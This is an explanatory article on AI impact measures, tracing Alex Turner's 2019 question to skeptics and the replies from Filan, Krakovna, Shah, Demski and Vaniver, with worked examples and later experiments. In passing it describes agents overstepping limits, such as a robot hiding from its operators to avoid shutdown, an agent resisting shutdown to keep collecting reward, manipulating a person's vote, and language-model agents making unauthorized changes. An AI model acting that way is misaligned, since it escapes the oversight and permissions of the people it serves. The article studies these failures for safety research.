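# "Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures?" and the skeptics' arguments

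## What is an impact measure, and what did Turner ask its critics?

An impact measure is a number that represents how much an artificial agent's actions change the world. Designers subtract it from the agent's reward to discourage changes that the task doesn't require. The idea comes from AI safety research, and most work on it uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Some researchers hoped that such a penalty could keep even a powerful system with a badly chosen goal from doing great damage, but others expected little of it. In April 2019, Alex Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State University who had designed one of the leading measures, asked the skeptics for their reasons.

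Suppose a designer rewards a robot for crossing a room to the door quickly. If a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot has no reason to walk around it, because the reward doesn't count the vase and the detour takes longer. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the room also holds a lamp, a cat and many other things that nobody thought to list. In this literature, a side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not require. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) says that rewarding an agent for making a widget may be easy, but penalizing the multitude of possible bad side effects is hard.

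### Reward minus a penalty

A flat ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase, but it would also forbid too much. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, pair the vase with an omelette. An agent with orders to make an omelette has to break eggs, which nobody can undo either, and under a ban it could not cook at any reward. They therefore put a price on change instead of forbidding it. At each step the agent receives

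$$r(s_t, a_t) \;-\; \lambda \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, a full description of the environment at one moment. The action leads to the state $s_{t+1}$, and $d$ measures how far that state is from the baseline $s'_{t+1}$, the situation the designer compares it with. The penalty weight λ (Krakovna and colleagues write β) sets how heavily this difference counts against the reward. The formula does not distinguish intended effects, such as breaking the eggs, from accidents, such as breaking the vase. The agent breaks the eggs because the reward for the omelette is greater than the penalty, and it spares the vase because the reward for saving a few steps is not.

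Choosing the baseline is hard. An obvious candidate is the agent's starting state, but the world also changes on its own. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. An agent penalized for departures from the starting state takes the dish off the belt, because a person eating it is an irreversible change. Using what would have happened if the agent had never acted as the baseline removes this incentive to interfere, since the customer would have eaten anyway, but it can give the agent an incentive to undo its own work. In a second toy world, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before the vase reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Once the agent has collected its reward, it puts the vase back on the belt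 to avoid further penalties.

The usual remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, taking all the agent's earlier actions as given, so that the agent is penalized only once for each change. But putting a vase on a moving belt breaks nothing at that instant, so the calculation also has to project what would follow from each option if the agent did nothing afterwards. Even then, the baseline can be harmful. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats the example of a self-driving car entering a bend, where doing nothing means a crash.

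### Two ways to measure the change

With a baseline in hand, the designer still needs the deviation $d$. One could ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline from where the agent now is. That measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to repair this. It takes every state the environment could be in, asks how easily the agent can reach that state from the current situation and how easily it could have done so from the baseline, and averages the losses:

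$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

$R(x; y)$ is the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It equals 1 if the agent is already in $y$, shrinks as the best route takes more steps, and is 0 if no route exists. $|S|$ is the number of states. The "max" discards gains in reachability, so only losses count.

Suppose a room has one vase, and the measure ignores the length of routes. The agent can stand in any of $n$ places with the vase whole or broken, which makes $2n$ states. Before the agent acts, it can reach all of them, because it can still break the vase later. Once it walks into the vase, it can never return to the $n$ states with a whole vase, so the average loss is one half. Walking around the vase loses nothing. If reaching the door earns a reward of 1 and the detour reduces that reward by 0.02 through lost time, any λ above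 0.04 sends the agent around. If breaking eggs also closes off half the states, and the omelette earns a reward of 1, the agent will still cook at any λ below 2. The loss also grows with the number of vases broken. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking one closes off half the states and breaking all of them closes off nearly every state.

Turner's measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP), replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, start from the everyday observation that pursuing one goal affects one's ability to pursue others: an hour spent reading a paper is an hour not spent learning woodworking. The designer gives the agent its primary reward $R$ and also a set of auxiliary rewards $R_1, \dots, R_N$, other goals that the agent does not pursue but whose attainability it tracks. For each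 of these the agent learns a value $Q_i(s,a)$, the most it could expect to collect of reward $i$ over time if it took action $a$ now and then devoted itself to that goal. Before acting, it compares this with $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

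Suppose the agent in the vase example has three auxiliary goals: a whole vase, a broken vase, and standing by the window. Ignoring time again, each attainable value is 1 or 0. If the agent does nothing now, it could still achieve any of the three, so the denominator is 3. Walking into the vase takes the first value from 1 to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the scaled penalty is one third. At λ = 0.67, the default in the paper's experiments, the collision's penalty is about 0.22, far more than the agent loses by taking the detour. Real Q-values do include time, so almost any step shifts them a little. When Turner and colleagues set the discount factor low, so that the agent gave most weight to the near future, movement itself was heavily penalized.

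The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on arbitrary units, so multiplying every auxiliary reward by a thousand leaves the penalty unchanged. It also makes λ easier to interpret in some cases. In the experiments, an episode ended when the agent reached its goal, after which it could attain none of the auxiliary goals. The numerator then equalled the denominator, so the agent netted 1 − λ for finishing, and it never finished when λ was above 1.

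AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses because Turner and colleagues had shutdown in mind, even though nobody minds an agent becoming better able to do the right thing. A factory robot might predict that its operators will switch it off if it does nothing. Hiding from them would raise its ability to achieve almost every auxiliary goal compared with being off, so a measure that counts only losses would not penalize hiding. AUP does, because it takes the absolute value of each change. AUP is otherwise closely related to relative reachability. Under certain conditions, the two are the same if AUP counts only losses and uses one auxiliary reward per state, with a reward of 1 for reaching that state.

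Researchers still build on the formula. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalizes the Q-values to arbitrary scoring functions. Turner fixed λ in advance, but this paper adjusts it while the system runs, using statistical methods that bound the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

### Measuring without human values

Nobody told the agent in either calculation that people like vases. Relative reachability counts states, and AUP can work with random auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues found that five random rewards sufficed in small gridworlds, which are simple environments made of squares on a board. They took this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal correlates with the ability to achieve many others. Breaking a vase, they wrote, "interferes with every objective involving vases", and the designers' true objective may well be one of those. An agent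 that stays able to achieve arbitrary goals will often stay able to achieve the correct one too. The designers can then notice that they specified the reward badly and correct it before the damage is permanent.

Turner wanted a value-agnostic impact measure, meaning one that needs no information about what humans care about. The main alternative was value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want from their behavior, judgments or surroundings. An impact penalty matters most when value learning has gone wrong. Turner argued in 2018 that if the penalty also rests on learned values, the same error can defeat both the goal and the safeguard. A second, practical reason was that anyone with a robust measure of how much *bad* change an action causes could tell the agent to minimize it, and would already have solved the alignment problem.

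This was one item in a long list of requirements that Turner drew up before publishing AUP. In August 2019, in a comment under Barnett's *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019), Turner no longer wanted the list as a "guiding star" and thought that three requirements proposed by the researcher Rohin Shah were about right. But Turner kept the larger ambition. The opening post of *Reframing Impact*, a series Turner began that summer, presents an impact measure as the first proposed safeguard that might stop a powerful agent with an imperfect objective from ruining things without assuming anything about that objective.

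### The grant and the question

A grant prompted Turner's question. In spring 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives money to work on humanity's long-run prospects, awarded Turner $30,000 out of a round of $875,150. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, wrote the recommendation, though, unusually, he doubted the research that had made Turner known. In the fund's *April 2019* (2019), Habryka judged work on impact measures "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of alignment, and added that a variety of other researchers agreed.

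Habryka's reasons for funding the work concerned Turner and the way Turner worked. Turner had worked through and publicly reviewed many mathematics textbooks, asked for advice on what to study, and started on open problems long before finishing the usual preparation. The write-ups were clear, and they had quickly led to new contributions and a collaboration with DeepMind's safety team. Habryka asked readers to take the grant as an endorsement of this process and not of the research direction. Part of the application went beyond impact measures. Turner wanted time away from teaching to think about corrigibility (an agent's willingness to accept correction) and mild optimization (designing agents that do not search as hard as they can for the highest-scoring plan).

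Habryka's doubts were still serious. Without the endorsement of trusted researchers who were excited about impact measures, Habryka would have made no recommendation, or at least a smaller one, and would have worried about drawing attention away from more promising approaches and spreading "somewhat dubious philosophical assumptions" through the field. The write-up gave Turner a verdict and reported that others shared it, but it did not name those assumptions or explain why progress was unlikely. Habryka also conceded not having spent enough time on the subject to put much weight on their own view.

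On 10 April 2019, Turner quoted Habryka's passage on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss their work, and asked for the "intuitions, experience, and facts" behind the pessimism. He distinguished two grounds for it. Critics might think the measurement problem is too hard for research to get far, or that even a full solution would not be very useful. A critic who holds the second view does not need to find a flaw in AUP, and better experiments would not answer the objection. Turner also listed the reasons he had come up with in five timed minutes, several of them about competition between developers and about a world that gradually drifts off course.

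Seven people posted answers: Vaniver, Abram Demski, Daniel Filan, Wei Dai, Victoria Krakovna, avturchin, and a user named ofer, who quoted Rohin Shah. Krakovna, the lead author of the relative reachability paper, was listing problems with a line of research she had helped to found.

Eli Tyre, who had received a grant in the same round, applauded Turner for sitting down with a timer but called the resulting list "blatantly one-sided". Tyre objected that generating arguments for only one side of a question biases the search, and proposed spending five minutes on the best case for pessimism and five on the best case for optimism, then attacking each list with counterarguments, and replies to those, until neither side moved. Tyre later withdrew full endorsement of the comment because it did not quite capture the intended habit of mind, but still recommended the procedure. The objection is partly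 fair, since a list of reasons for pessimism can show what might go wrong but not how likely it is. However, Turner had asked for the critics' reasons, not a balanced estimate.

Turner had promised not to argue with critics in the post, and to push back in the comments only for clarification. Wei Dai objected that he would rather see Turner argue back, to find out which objections held up. Turner answered that rebuttals at that point would look strange and shaky because readers lacked the background for them. He thought the 2018 post introducing AUP had spent too long stating conclusions and too little time building the intuitions behind them, and he did not want to dismiss people's concerns without giving his full reasons. He planned to wait for a new series of posts to do that, and offered in the meantime to tell Dai privately which concerns he thought were mistaken.

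Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, began the promised series, *Reframing Impact* (2019), in July. It ran to fifteen posts over about nine months. The first part is about why some events strike people as big deals, and only the last part covers how one might build a restrained agent. The direct reply to the April thread came in the fourteenth post, "Reasons for Excitement about Impact of Impact Measure Research".

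## Can impact be measured without knowing what humans value?

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, gave the most direct argument in the April thread against Turner's hope for a value-agnostic measure. He pointed out that a computer that does anything important gives off heat, which moves the air around it and eventually changes the weather. It also changes when people do things, because they wait for a program to finish or a program reroutes the city's traffic, and so they meet different people and have different children.

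At the level of particles, every useful action changes almost everything, so an impact measure must leave out most changes to tell a careful action from a reckless one. Filan thought that choosing what to leave out would take a description of the world very close to the one people use to judge how good a situation is. Getting that description would probably take about as much human input as value learning, and anyone who had it could do value learning directly and drop the impact measure. Filan called this an impression more than a belief, and could not convince himself that no good method existed.

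Suppose a room is described by 1,000 yes-or-no features, 999 about the air and one about whether the vase is whole. Any movement stirs the air, giving each air feature a 50% chance of differing from what it would have been had the agent stood still. Walking around the vase therefore changes about 500 features, and walking through it changes about 501. Chance alone typically shifts the count by about 16, which hides the effect of breaking the vase. A higher penalty weight does not help. If the detour reduces the agent's reward by 0.02, the penalty per changed feature must exceed 0.02 to make sparing the vase worthwhile, but then the penalty for the air alone is more than 10. The reward for reaching the door is only 1, so the agent never moves.

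Krakovna put these irrelevant factors at the top of her list of concerns. She considered limiting what the agent can perceive, since an agent that cannot see air molecules would treat all their arrangements as one state, as people do. But people can't easily see poisonous gas either, and they would want the agent to notice it.

Wei Dai had a broader doubt. He expected impact penalties to work in toy models but fail in the real world, because what counts as a negative side effect there seems too complex to capture. He thought AUP tries to get around this by aiming only to prevent catastrophes. That goal may well need less detail about human concerns, since a measure could stop an agent from seizing a power grid without measuring whether it breaks vases.

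The user avturchin argued that knowing an action's real impact would require following its consequences to the end of time and judging them by human values. In avturchin's example, a robot leaves a vase where it stands, which looks harmless until someone cracks their head on it. The choice then looks high-impact. If the victim turns out to have been the next Hitler, avturchin would call the choice low-impact again, because history did not take a much worse course. The need for human values follows from avturchin's definition, which already made impact a matter of how history goes by our values. But a penalty doesn't need to track consequences to the end of time, because it can use what the agent expects when it acts instead of what eventually happens.

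Vaniver questioned whether impact was a separate problem. Splitting a problem in two helps only if one can solve each part without the other, and Vaniver thought impact measures failed this test. They might be part of how one implements a solution to alignment, but solving them separately would not help find that solution. When a commenter asked why a correct penalty would not be enough, Vaniver replied that a faulty goal may overvalue some option so much that the agent acts despite the penalty. A penalty of 0.22 for breaking the vase stops an agent that gains 0.02 by doing so, but not one whose faulty reward gives it 10. Vaniver still thought the research was useful, because relative reachability had made it clear how much human valuation has to go into the description of states before a statistic computed over them means anything.

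### Goals instead of features

Filan's argument applies most easily to measures that count changed features, but AUP instead tracks the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals. If one of those goals is to have a whole vase, an agent that walks around the vase can still achieve it, no matter how the air has moved. Krakovna accepted this part of the defense. In a chaotic world, every action is irreversible, even inaction, but an agent can keep its options even though no exact state lasts.

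Turner illustrated the difference with two choices: rotating a distant, permanently unreachable shell of the universe by 180 degrees, or ruining the planet except for what you personally need to survive. Relative reachability rates the rotation as maximally impactful, because afterwards you can reach none of the states you could have reached before. If impact is instead measured by your ability to get what you want, the rotation hardly matters, but ruining the planet does.

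But the escape depends on which goals the agent tracks. Krakovna expected random auxiliary rewards to make the air count again, because most of them would reward particular configurations of molecules. If a random reward gives equal weight to all 1,000 features of the room, the vase accounts for a thousandth of it. Turner denied that the version of AUP he proposed for the real world would behave this way, and asked what would happen if the only auxiliary reward were 1 while the agent stayed switched on and 0 otherwise. Krakovna replied that her objection did not apply to that reward because it was not random.

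Turner's fuller reply was that his critics had misunderstood what impact is. In *Attainable Utility Theory*, a post in the *Reframing Impact* series, he argues that people feel an event's impact when it changes their beliefs about how well they can get what they want. A taxi driver who doesn't mind where the next fare goes learns something and changes route when the passenger names an address, but feels no impact in this sense. On this view, it is a mistake to start by dividing the world into separate "effects" and deciding which to count.

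Filan answered that choosing the auxiliary rewards means choosing what counts as impact. If those rewards are too far from what people care about, the penalty either stops the agent from doing anything or misses the harm. Turner asked Filan whether he had a central example of this failure in mind, and Filan did not.

Filan's answer is nonetheless persuasive because of a distinction Rohin Shah drew in the same discussion between Turner's theory and AUP. The theory explains impact by a person's actual goals, but AUP has no access to those goals, so it substitutes others. The theory can therefore be right about why a broken vase matters to people without guaranteeing that a particular set of substitutes will register the break. After talking with Shah, Krakovna reached a similar conclusion more formally. A measure can depend on arbitrary choices about how to describe the world, such as whether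 green and blue vases count as different states. She concluded that avoiding this requires building the measure on the coarsest description that still separates any two situations with different true rewards. Finding that description requires knowing which differences matter to people.

Impact measures also differ in whose abilities they measure. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Filan pointed out to Turner that a broken vase is bad because its owner loses it, whereas AUP tracks what the robot can do. Turner said this choice was largely for convenience, because it is hard to specify what actions a human has available. If people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, then its abilities limit how much those people can lose. *Be Considerate* (2021) instead uses value functions that may belong to different agents, which brings back the problem of finding out what those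 agents want.

### Butterfly effects

The path from waste heat to different children is a butterfly effect, a large and hard-to-predict consequence of a small action. Krakovna agreed with Filan that this was a major problem and that no sensible description removes it, because people care who exists. In her view, if the measure penalizes butterfly effects, no action is low-impact, since even taking a different route to work may change who is born. But if it exempts them, a capable agent may learn to get what it wants by causing them on purpose.

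Krakovna thinks people avoid the problem by holding themselves responsible only for what they could easily predict. Someone who walks into a busy street and is hit by a car is responsible for the accident, but someone hit by a brick falling from a building isn't. One could imitate this by giving the agent a weak model of the future, but that would also make the agent less useful.

Turner thought the dilemma came from the habit of counting discrete effects, and he was at least partly right. AUP works with expected values, so its penalty leaves out consequences the agent cannot foresee but includes those it foresees and plans for, provided they change how well it could achieve some auxiliary goal. That condition brings back Filan's objection. On AXRP (2021), Krakovna imagined an agent that gives Charlie apricots for breakfast, though Charlie wants biscuits, to make Charlie vote a certain way.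 If the auxiliary goals were about vases and doors, the penalty would not include the effect on Charlie's vote.

Filan and Krakovna both suggested supplementing the penalty with other methods. Filan was most hopeful about tools that look inside a system and detect when it is deliberately optimizing a part of the world it should leave alone, such as who will be alive in the distant future. He warned that these tools might require several philosophical advances, including an account of what it means for a system's thoughts to refer to something. Krakovna suggested in the interview that an agent whose behavior people can understand would have less room for such schemes, since someone could ask why Charlie got apricots. She did not know whether this would work.

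### Easier than learning all of human values

Krakovna accepted much of Filan's argument but rejected its last step. She thought it might be impossible for a measure to be both useful and truly value-agnostic, but that this mattered little if building a useful measure was still easier than learning human values in general. By the time of the interview she considered a useful value-agnostic measure "probably not possible", and the researcher David Lindner and colleagues also concluded that existing measures still need a notion of value. Krakovna mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the bucket might hold special water that somebody needs, and only information about human preferences distinguishes the two cases.

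Her evidence that the task might be easier was Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), a method from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019). It needs no ratings or demonstrations. The idea is that people have already arranged the places where they live, so a robot can learn about their preferences from how it finds things. If Alice has been walking around a room for some time and the vase in the middle is still whole, she has probably been avoiding it.

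The robot scores each possible set of preferences θ by how likely it makes the state $s_0$ in which the robot starts work:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

It then picks the θ with the highest score. Suppose that someone indifferent to vases would have had a 50% chance of breaking this one, and someone who cared would have had almost none. The vase is then about twice as likely to be intact if Alice cares. The robot learns much less about carpets, which look the same whether or not she minds walking on them.

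Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with relative reachability and with a simple penalty on departures from the initial features in a few small worlds. All three agents left the vase unbroken in the basic room. In another room, a toy train ran on a track. The agent with the simple penalty immediately broke the train to keep its position from changing, while the other two left it alone. When the train needed a fresh battery to keep running, relative reachability counted changing the battery as a side effect, so its agent let the train stop unless the task reward covered the train. The RLSP agent saw one battery missing and the train still running, inferred that Alice wanted it to run, and put in the next battery.

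But when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, the RLSP robot broke it, while robots using either penalty did not. The RLSP robot knew where Alice had started, so the intact vase was no evidence that she had taken care to avoid it. A penalty on change also protects things their owners never needed to protect, which is a reason to keep one even when the robot can learn some of what people value.

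RLSP supports Krakovna's position less than it first appears to. The researchers gave the robot the dynamics of each world and a short list of features, such as the number of broken vases. The list already left out the air, and Filan thought that leaving it out would require human values. The algorithm in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) instead learns its own features, and in the physics simulator MuJoCo it recovered fairly good performance from a handful of observed states. The paper also says that information from the state cannot completely replace supervision of the reward.

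### The test Krakovna asked for

Krakovna thought the most informative next step was to test impact measures beyond gridworlds, for example in Atari games, to see whether these problems were fatal. The first serious attempt used SafeLife, a benchmark built on Conway's Game of Life, where each grid cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive, and small disturbances can spread far. Its designers, Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

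Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife in 2020. SafeLife has billions of states, while the gridworlds in the earlier paper had dozens. The agent earned reward for maintaining gray cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. The grid also contained patterns of green cells, which did not affect the task reward. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

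The agent first took random actions for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. This number became the only auxiliary reward, so nobody chose it to protect green cells. Over the next million steps, another network learned to estimate how much of this reward the agent could obtain. The agent then trained for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares this agent with one that used the same standard learning algorithm without a penalty.

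| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain gray cells | higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% |
| Maintain gray cells among more green ones | lower | 63% |
| Maintain gray cells while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

The last row is the best evidence that AUP can handle an environment that changes on its own. A simpler agent, penalized for every cell that differed from the starting state, did well at avoiding side effects in the three static tasks. When yellow cells appeared at random, it moved erratically and usually got no reward, much like the agent penalized for moving air. Part of the problem was that using the starting state as the baseline penalized the agent for changes it had not caused.

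Adding auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects in gridworlds, but here four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than one, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. When λ was too high, the agent stopped moving. In a separate comparison of settings on the first task, the default setting left just over half of the side effects, not 28%. Results also varied with the randomly generated levels, and the main comparison tested agents on the same levels they had trained on.

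These results count against Dai's doubt more than against Filan's argument. Turner's agent protected patterns that nobody had told it about, in a world too large for anyone to list the possible side effects. But SafeLife has nothing like air in it. Its designers had already divided the world into a few kinds of cell, and the score counted only the green ones. The representation mattered even there, because when the experimenters replaced the learned number with a random combination of pixels, side effects fell only slightly on three tasks, though they fell by 48% on the one with random yellow cells.

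Filan returned to the argument in both interviews. He asked Krakovna what distinguishes a butterfly whose wingbeat changes next year's weather from someone who deliberately steers a hurricane into a city, other than that we care about one and not the other. He told Turner that people would want side effects on a gas described by its temperature and pressure, not by the position of every molecule. Turner wanted neither description, and proposed auxiliary goals in the same format as the agent's main reward, which would usually be about objects. Filan then asked whether AUP needs human values to supply the right kinds of variables, or the right level of objects. Turner agreed, at least for modest uses such as a robot that should not break things. With a system powerful enough to take over, he worried less about broken vases than about the system seizing power.

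Filan did not withdraw his objection, but this is a smaller demand than the one he made in 2019. Knowing that vases and people's health matter takes less information than knowing how to trade them off against each other, or even which changes to them are good. A designer could therefore have enough information for a penalty but too little for value learning, as Krakovna's position requires. Krakovna hoped that a household robot would pick up suitable variables while learning the tasks people gave it, though she had not tried to build one.

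She also said that basic tests in more realistic environments were still missing, and later work has not clearly supplied them. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used SafeLife again, but it trained a separate safety agent on the benchmark's own side-effect signal, so its system received information about what to protect. Turner's follow-up, *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), again used gridworlds because they are small enough for researchers to write down the true reward. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, adapted AUP's penalty to language-model agents but replaced the random rewards with evaluators for qualities such as safety and scope.

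Researchers who measure side effects in office software now build human judgment into the measurement. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) checks an agent's changes in each task against an explicit list of what the user authorized, so an agent with permission to move one meeting may not cancel the whole series. It tested eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and found unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The benchmark does not test an impact penalty or measure how much harm a change did.

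## Can a penalty be safe and still leave the agent useful?

An impact measure can look safe simply because it stops the agent from acting. Rohin Shah warned about this in March 2019, and the user ofer posted his warning as an answer in Turner's thread, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures?*. Shah thought it would be hard to design a measure that doesn't depend on human values and prevents every catastrophe while still letting the agent do useful things. He wrote that designers were clearly aiming for objectivity and safety but usually had little to say about usefulness. He expected a strong tradeoff between the three that designers would have to face at some point.

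Shah had made the same point in 2018 with a deliberately useless penalty. In Turner's first version of AUP the reward could not exceed 1, so a flat penalty of 1.01 on every action would keep the agent idle forever. Shah noted that this penalty met every requirement on Turner's published list except that impact should be a "natural kind", roughly a concept that isn't contrived. Turner answered that nobody had yet named a goal that an AUP agent could not pursue in some low-impact way, and warned that people often mistake "I don't see how to do it" for "it can't be done". But he said he had concentrated on ruling out bad behavior, and doubted he had spent more than five minutes thinking seriously about how to relax the measure. Shah was therefore right that designers had neglected usefulness, but he agreed that he had not proved the three requirements incompatible. He treated the claim as a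 challenge that each new proposal should answer.

Turner hoped that human approval would help. People are more likely to switch off an agent whose actions they dislike, and shutdown changes what the agent can achieve, so AUP should lean toward actions people approve of. Shah thought this would help only partly. An AUP agent could not stop an asteroid from wiping out humanity, even if it knew people wanted it to. Relying more on approval would also weaken Turner's claim that the measure was value-agnostic.

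### Three plans and one penalty weight

Suppose an agent has three options. Doing nothing has a reward of 0 and a penalty of 0. A careful plan has a reward of 10 and a penalty of 4, and a harmful plan has a reward of 16 and a penalty of 6. The agent picks whichever has the highest reward minus λ times the penalty. The careful plan beats doing nothing if 10 − 4λ > 0, which requires λ below 2.5. It beats the harmful plan if 10 − 4λ > 16 − 6λ, which requires λ above 3. No λ makes the agent pick the careful plan, even though the measure correctly gives the harmful plan the higher penalty.

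Now suppose a better measure cuts the careful plan's penalty to 1 and leaves the harmful plan's at 6. Any λ between 1.2 and 10 makes the agent choose the careful plan. Both measures give the harmful plan the same penalty, so a designer who thought only about disasters would see no difference between them. The improvement comes entirely from the smaller penalty on harmless work. Krakovna made this point at the end of her answer in the thread, saying that if a measure cannot distinguish low impact from high, penalizing high-impact actions also penalizes low-impact ones, and designers have to give up a lot of capability for safety.

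Even a good measure can fail if the goal is bad enough. If the penalties stay at 1 and 6 but a faulty goal assigns the harmful plan a value of 100 instead of 16, no λ works, because the careful plan needs λ above 18 to beat the harmful plan and below 10 to beat doing nothing. This is the case Vaniver had described to Turner, in which the agent accepts a correctly estimated penalty for an overestimated gain.

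### Loosening the penalty gradually

Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so Turner proposed starting with a penalty heavy enough to keep the agent idle and lowering λ slowly until the agent does something useful. The first plan to beat doing nothing is then the one with the most reward per unit of penalty. When the careful plan's penalty is 4, that ratio is 2.5 for the careful plan and about 2.67 for the harmful one. The agent therefore stays idle until λ drops just under 2.67 and then chooses the harmful plan, giving the designers no warning. The same happens just under 16.67 when the harmful plan is overvalued at 100.

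In *Reframing Impact*, Turner worked out when the procedure is safe. He assumed that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that every catastrophic plan has a much higher penalty than some plan the designers would accept. Suppose the acceptable plan has a reward of 0.4 and a penalty of 1, and every catastrophe has a penalty of at least 10. The acceptable plan beats doing nothing once λ is below 0.4. A catastrophe has a reward of at most 1, so it cannot beat the acceptable plan until λ falls below about 0.067. The designers can therefore reduce λ about sixfold from 0.4 without risking a catastrophe, and they don't need to know which catastrophes the goal overvalues.

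Capping rewards at 1 does not remove Vaniver's problem, though. If the designers divide the rewards of 100 and 10 by 100, the harmful plan is worth 1 and the careful plan only 0.1. The careful plan now comes first only if the harmful plan's penalty is more than ten times as high, and in the example it is only six times as high. The proposal therefore depends on the ratio between the penalties for catastrophic and acceptable plans. Turner accepted that designers would have to estimate this ratio informally, but thought they would at least be reasoning about the right quantity.

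They also need a safe starting point. In an exercise Turner set, a team has proved there is a wide gap between acceptable and catastrophic plans but still suspects its launch is unsafe. The team is right to worry, because the proof concerns a ratio and does not show that the first λ is high enough. Turner suggested starting at a level that allows about as much impact as making one paperclip.

The size of the steps matters too, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. Suppose the harmful plan, still overvalued at 100, has a penalty of 11. The agent then chooses the careful plan only when λ is between 9 and 10. A team that starts with λ at 20 and lowers it by 4 at a time will go from 12, where the agent does nothing, to 8, where it picks the harmful plan. Smaller steps take longer, and Turner listed the extra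 training time as a reason for pessimism in the post that opened the thread.

A fixed limit on impact would avoid some of this. With a limit of 5, the agent would choose the careful plan in every version of the example, no matter how much its goal overvalued the harmful plan. A commenter urged Turner to use a limit for this reason. Turner replied that his condition on the ratio was enough when rewards had an upper bound, and that there were theoretical reasons against limits. One drawback is that an agent already below the limit has no reason to reduce its impact further.

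### When doing nothing is a poor standard

Butterfly effects are one reason an impact measure may penalize ordinary work too heavily. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent with a powerful physics model has more trouble with these effects because it foresees more of them.

Krakovna had considered limiting the agent's foresight, but Lindner and colleagues advise against it, since an agent has to predict harm to avoid it. They prefer Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of two particular histories. If a storm next month is equally likely whether or not the agent acts, the measure would not count the agent's effect on which day it comes. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of nobody who had turned this idea into a working measure.

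Doing nothing is also a dangerous baseline for a moving car, and they note that imagining the agent idle from the start does not help if it took over from a human driver at full speed. Experts could write a safe default policy instead, but this takes time and isn't always possible. Projecting delayed effects causes a further problem because AUP assumes the agent will do nothing after its next action. An agent considering a jump must calculate the penalty as if it would make no effort to land.

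Agents that undo their own work are another unsolved problem. The agent that saves a vase from the belt should not put it back, but people sometimes want an agent to undo what it did. In an example from Krakovna's later work, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The usual remedy for undoing compares each action with doing nothing at that step. It penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, but does not reduce the penalty if the agent then closes it.

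Krakovna and her coauthors proposed letting agents undo things but rewarding them for as long as the task stays finished. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to protect the result may also outweigh the penalty for side effects. Many tasks also have no clear finishing point, and an agent that keeps collecting reward after its task is done has a reason to resist shutdown.

### Strong optimization against an imperfect measure

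The researcher Abram Demski compared impact penalties to a slider with "safety" at one end and "capability" at the other. He disliked having to rely on people to set it close enough to the safe end. He would have preferred a theory that identifies the setting that gets people the most of what they want. A method in which safety and capability go together would be better still, because nobody would gain by departing from it. Demski conceded that both might be unachievable, so he did not think this objection alone was a reason to ignore impact measures. If someone found a promising approach of either kind, impact measures would still seem desirable as a backup.

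Even as a backup, Demski preferred mild optimization, which limits how hard an agent searches for the highest-scoring plan, to an impact penalty. An agent with an impact penalty still searches as hard as it can, and the penalty only approximates what people want. If designers patch the measure to rule out one harmful plan, the agent moves to the nearest plan that the patch misses. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimizes for it. Demski considered this a reason for concern even when nobody could find a specific flaw in a measure.

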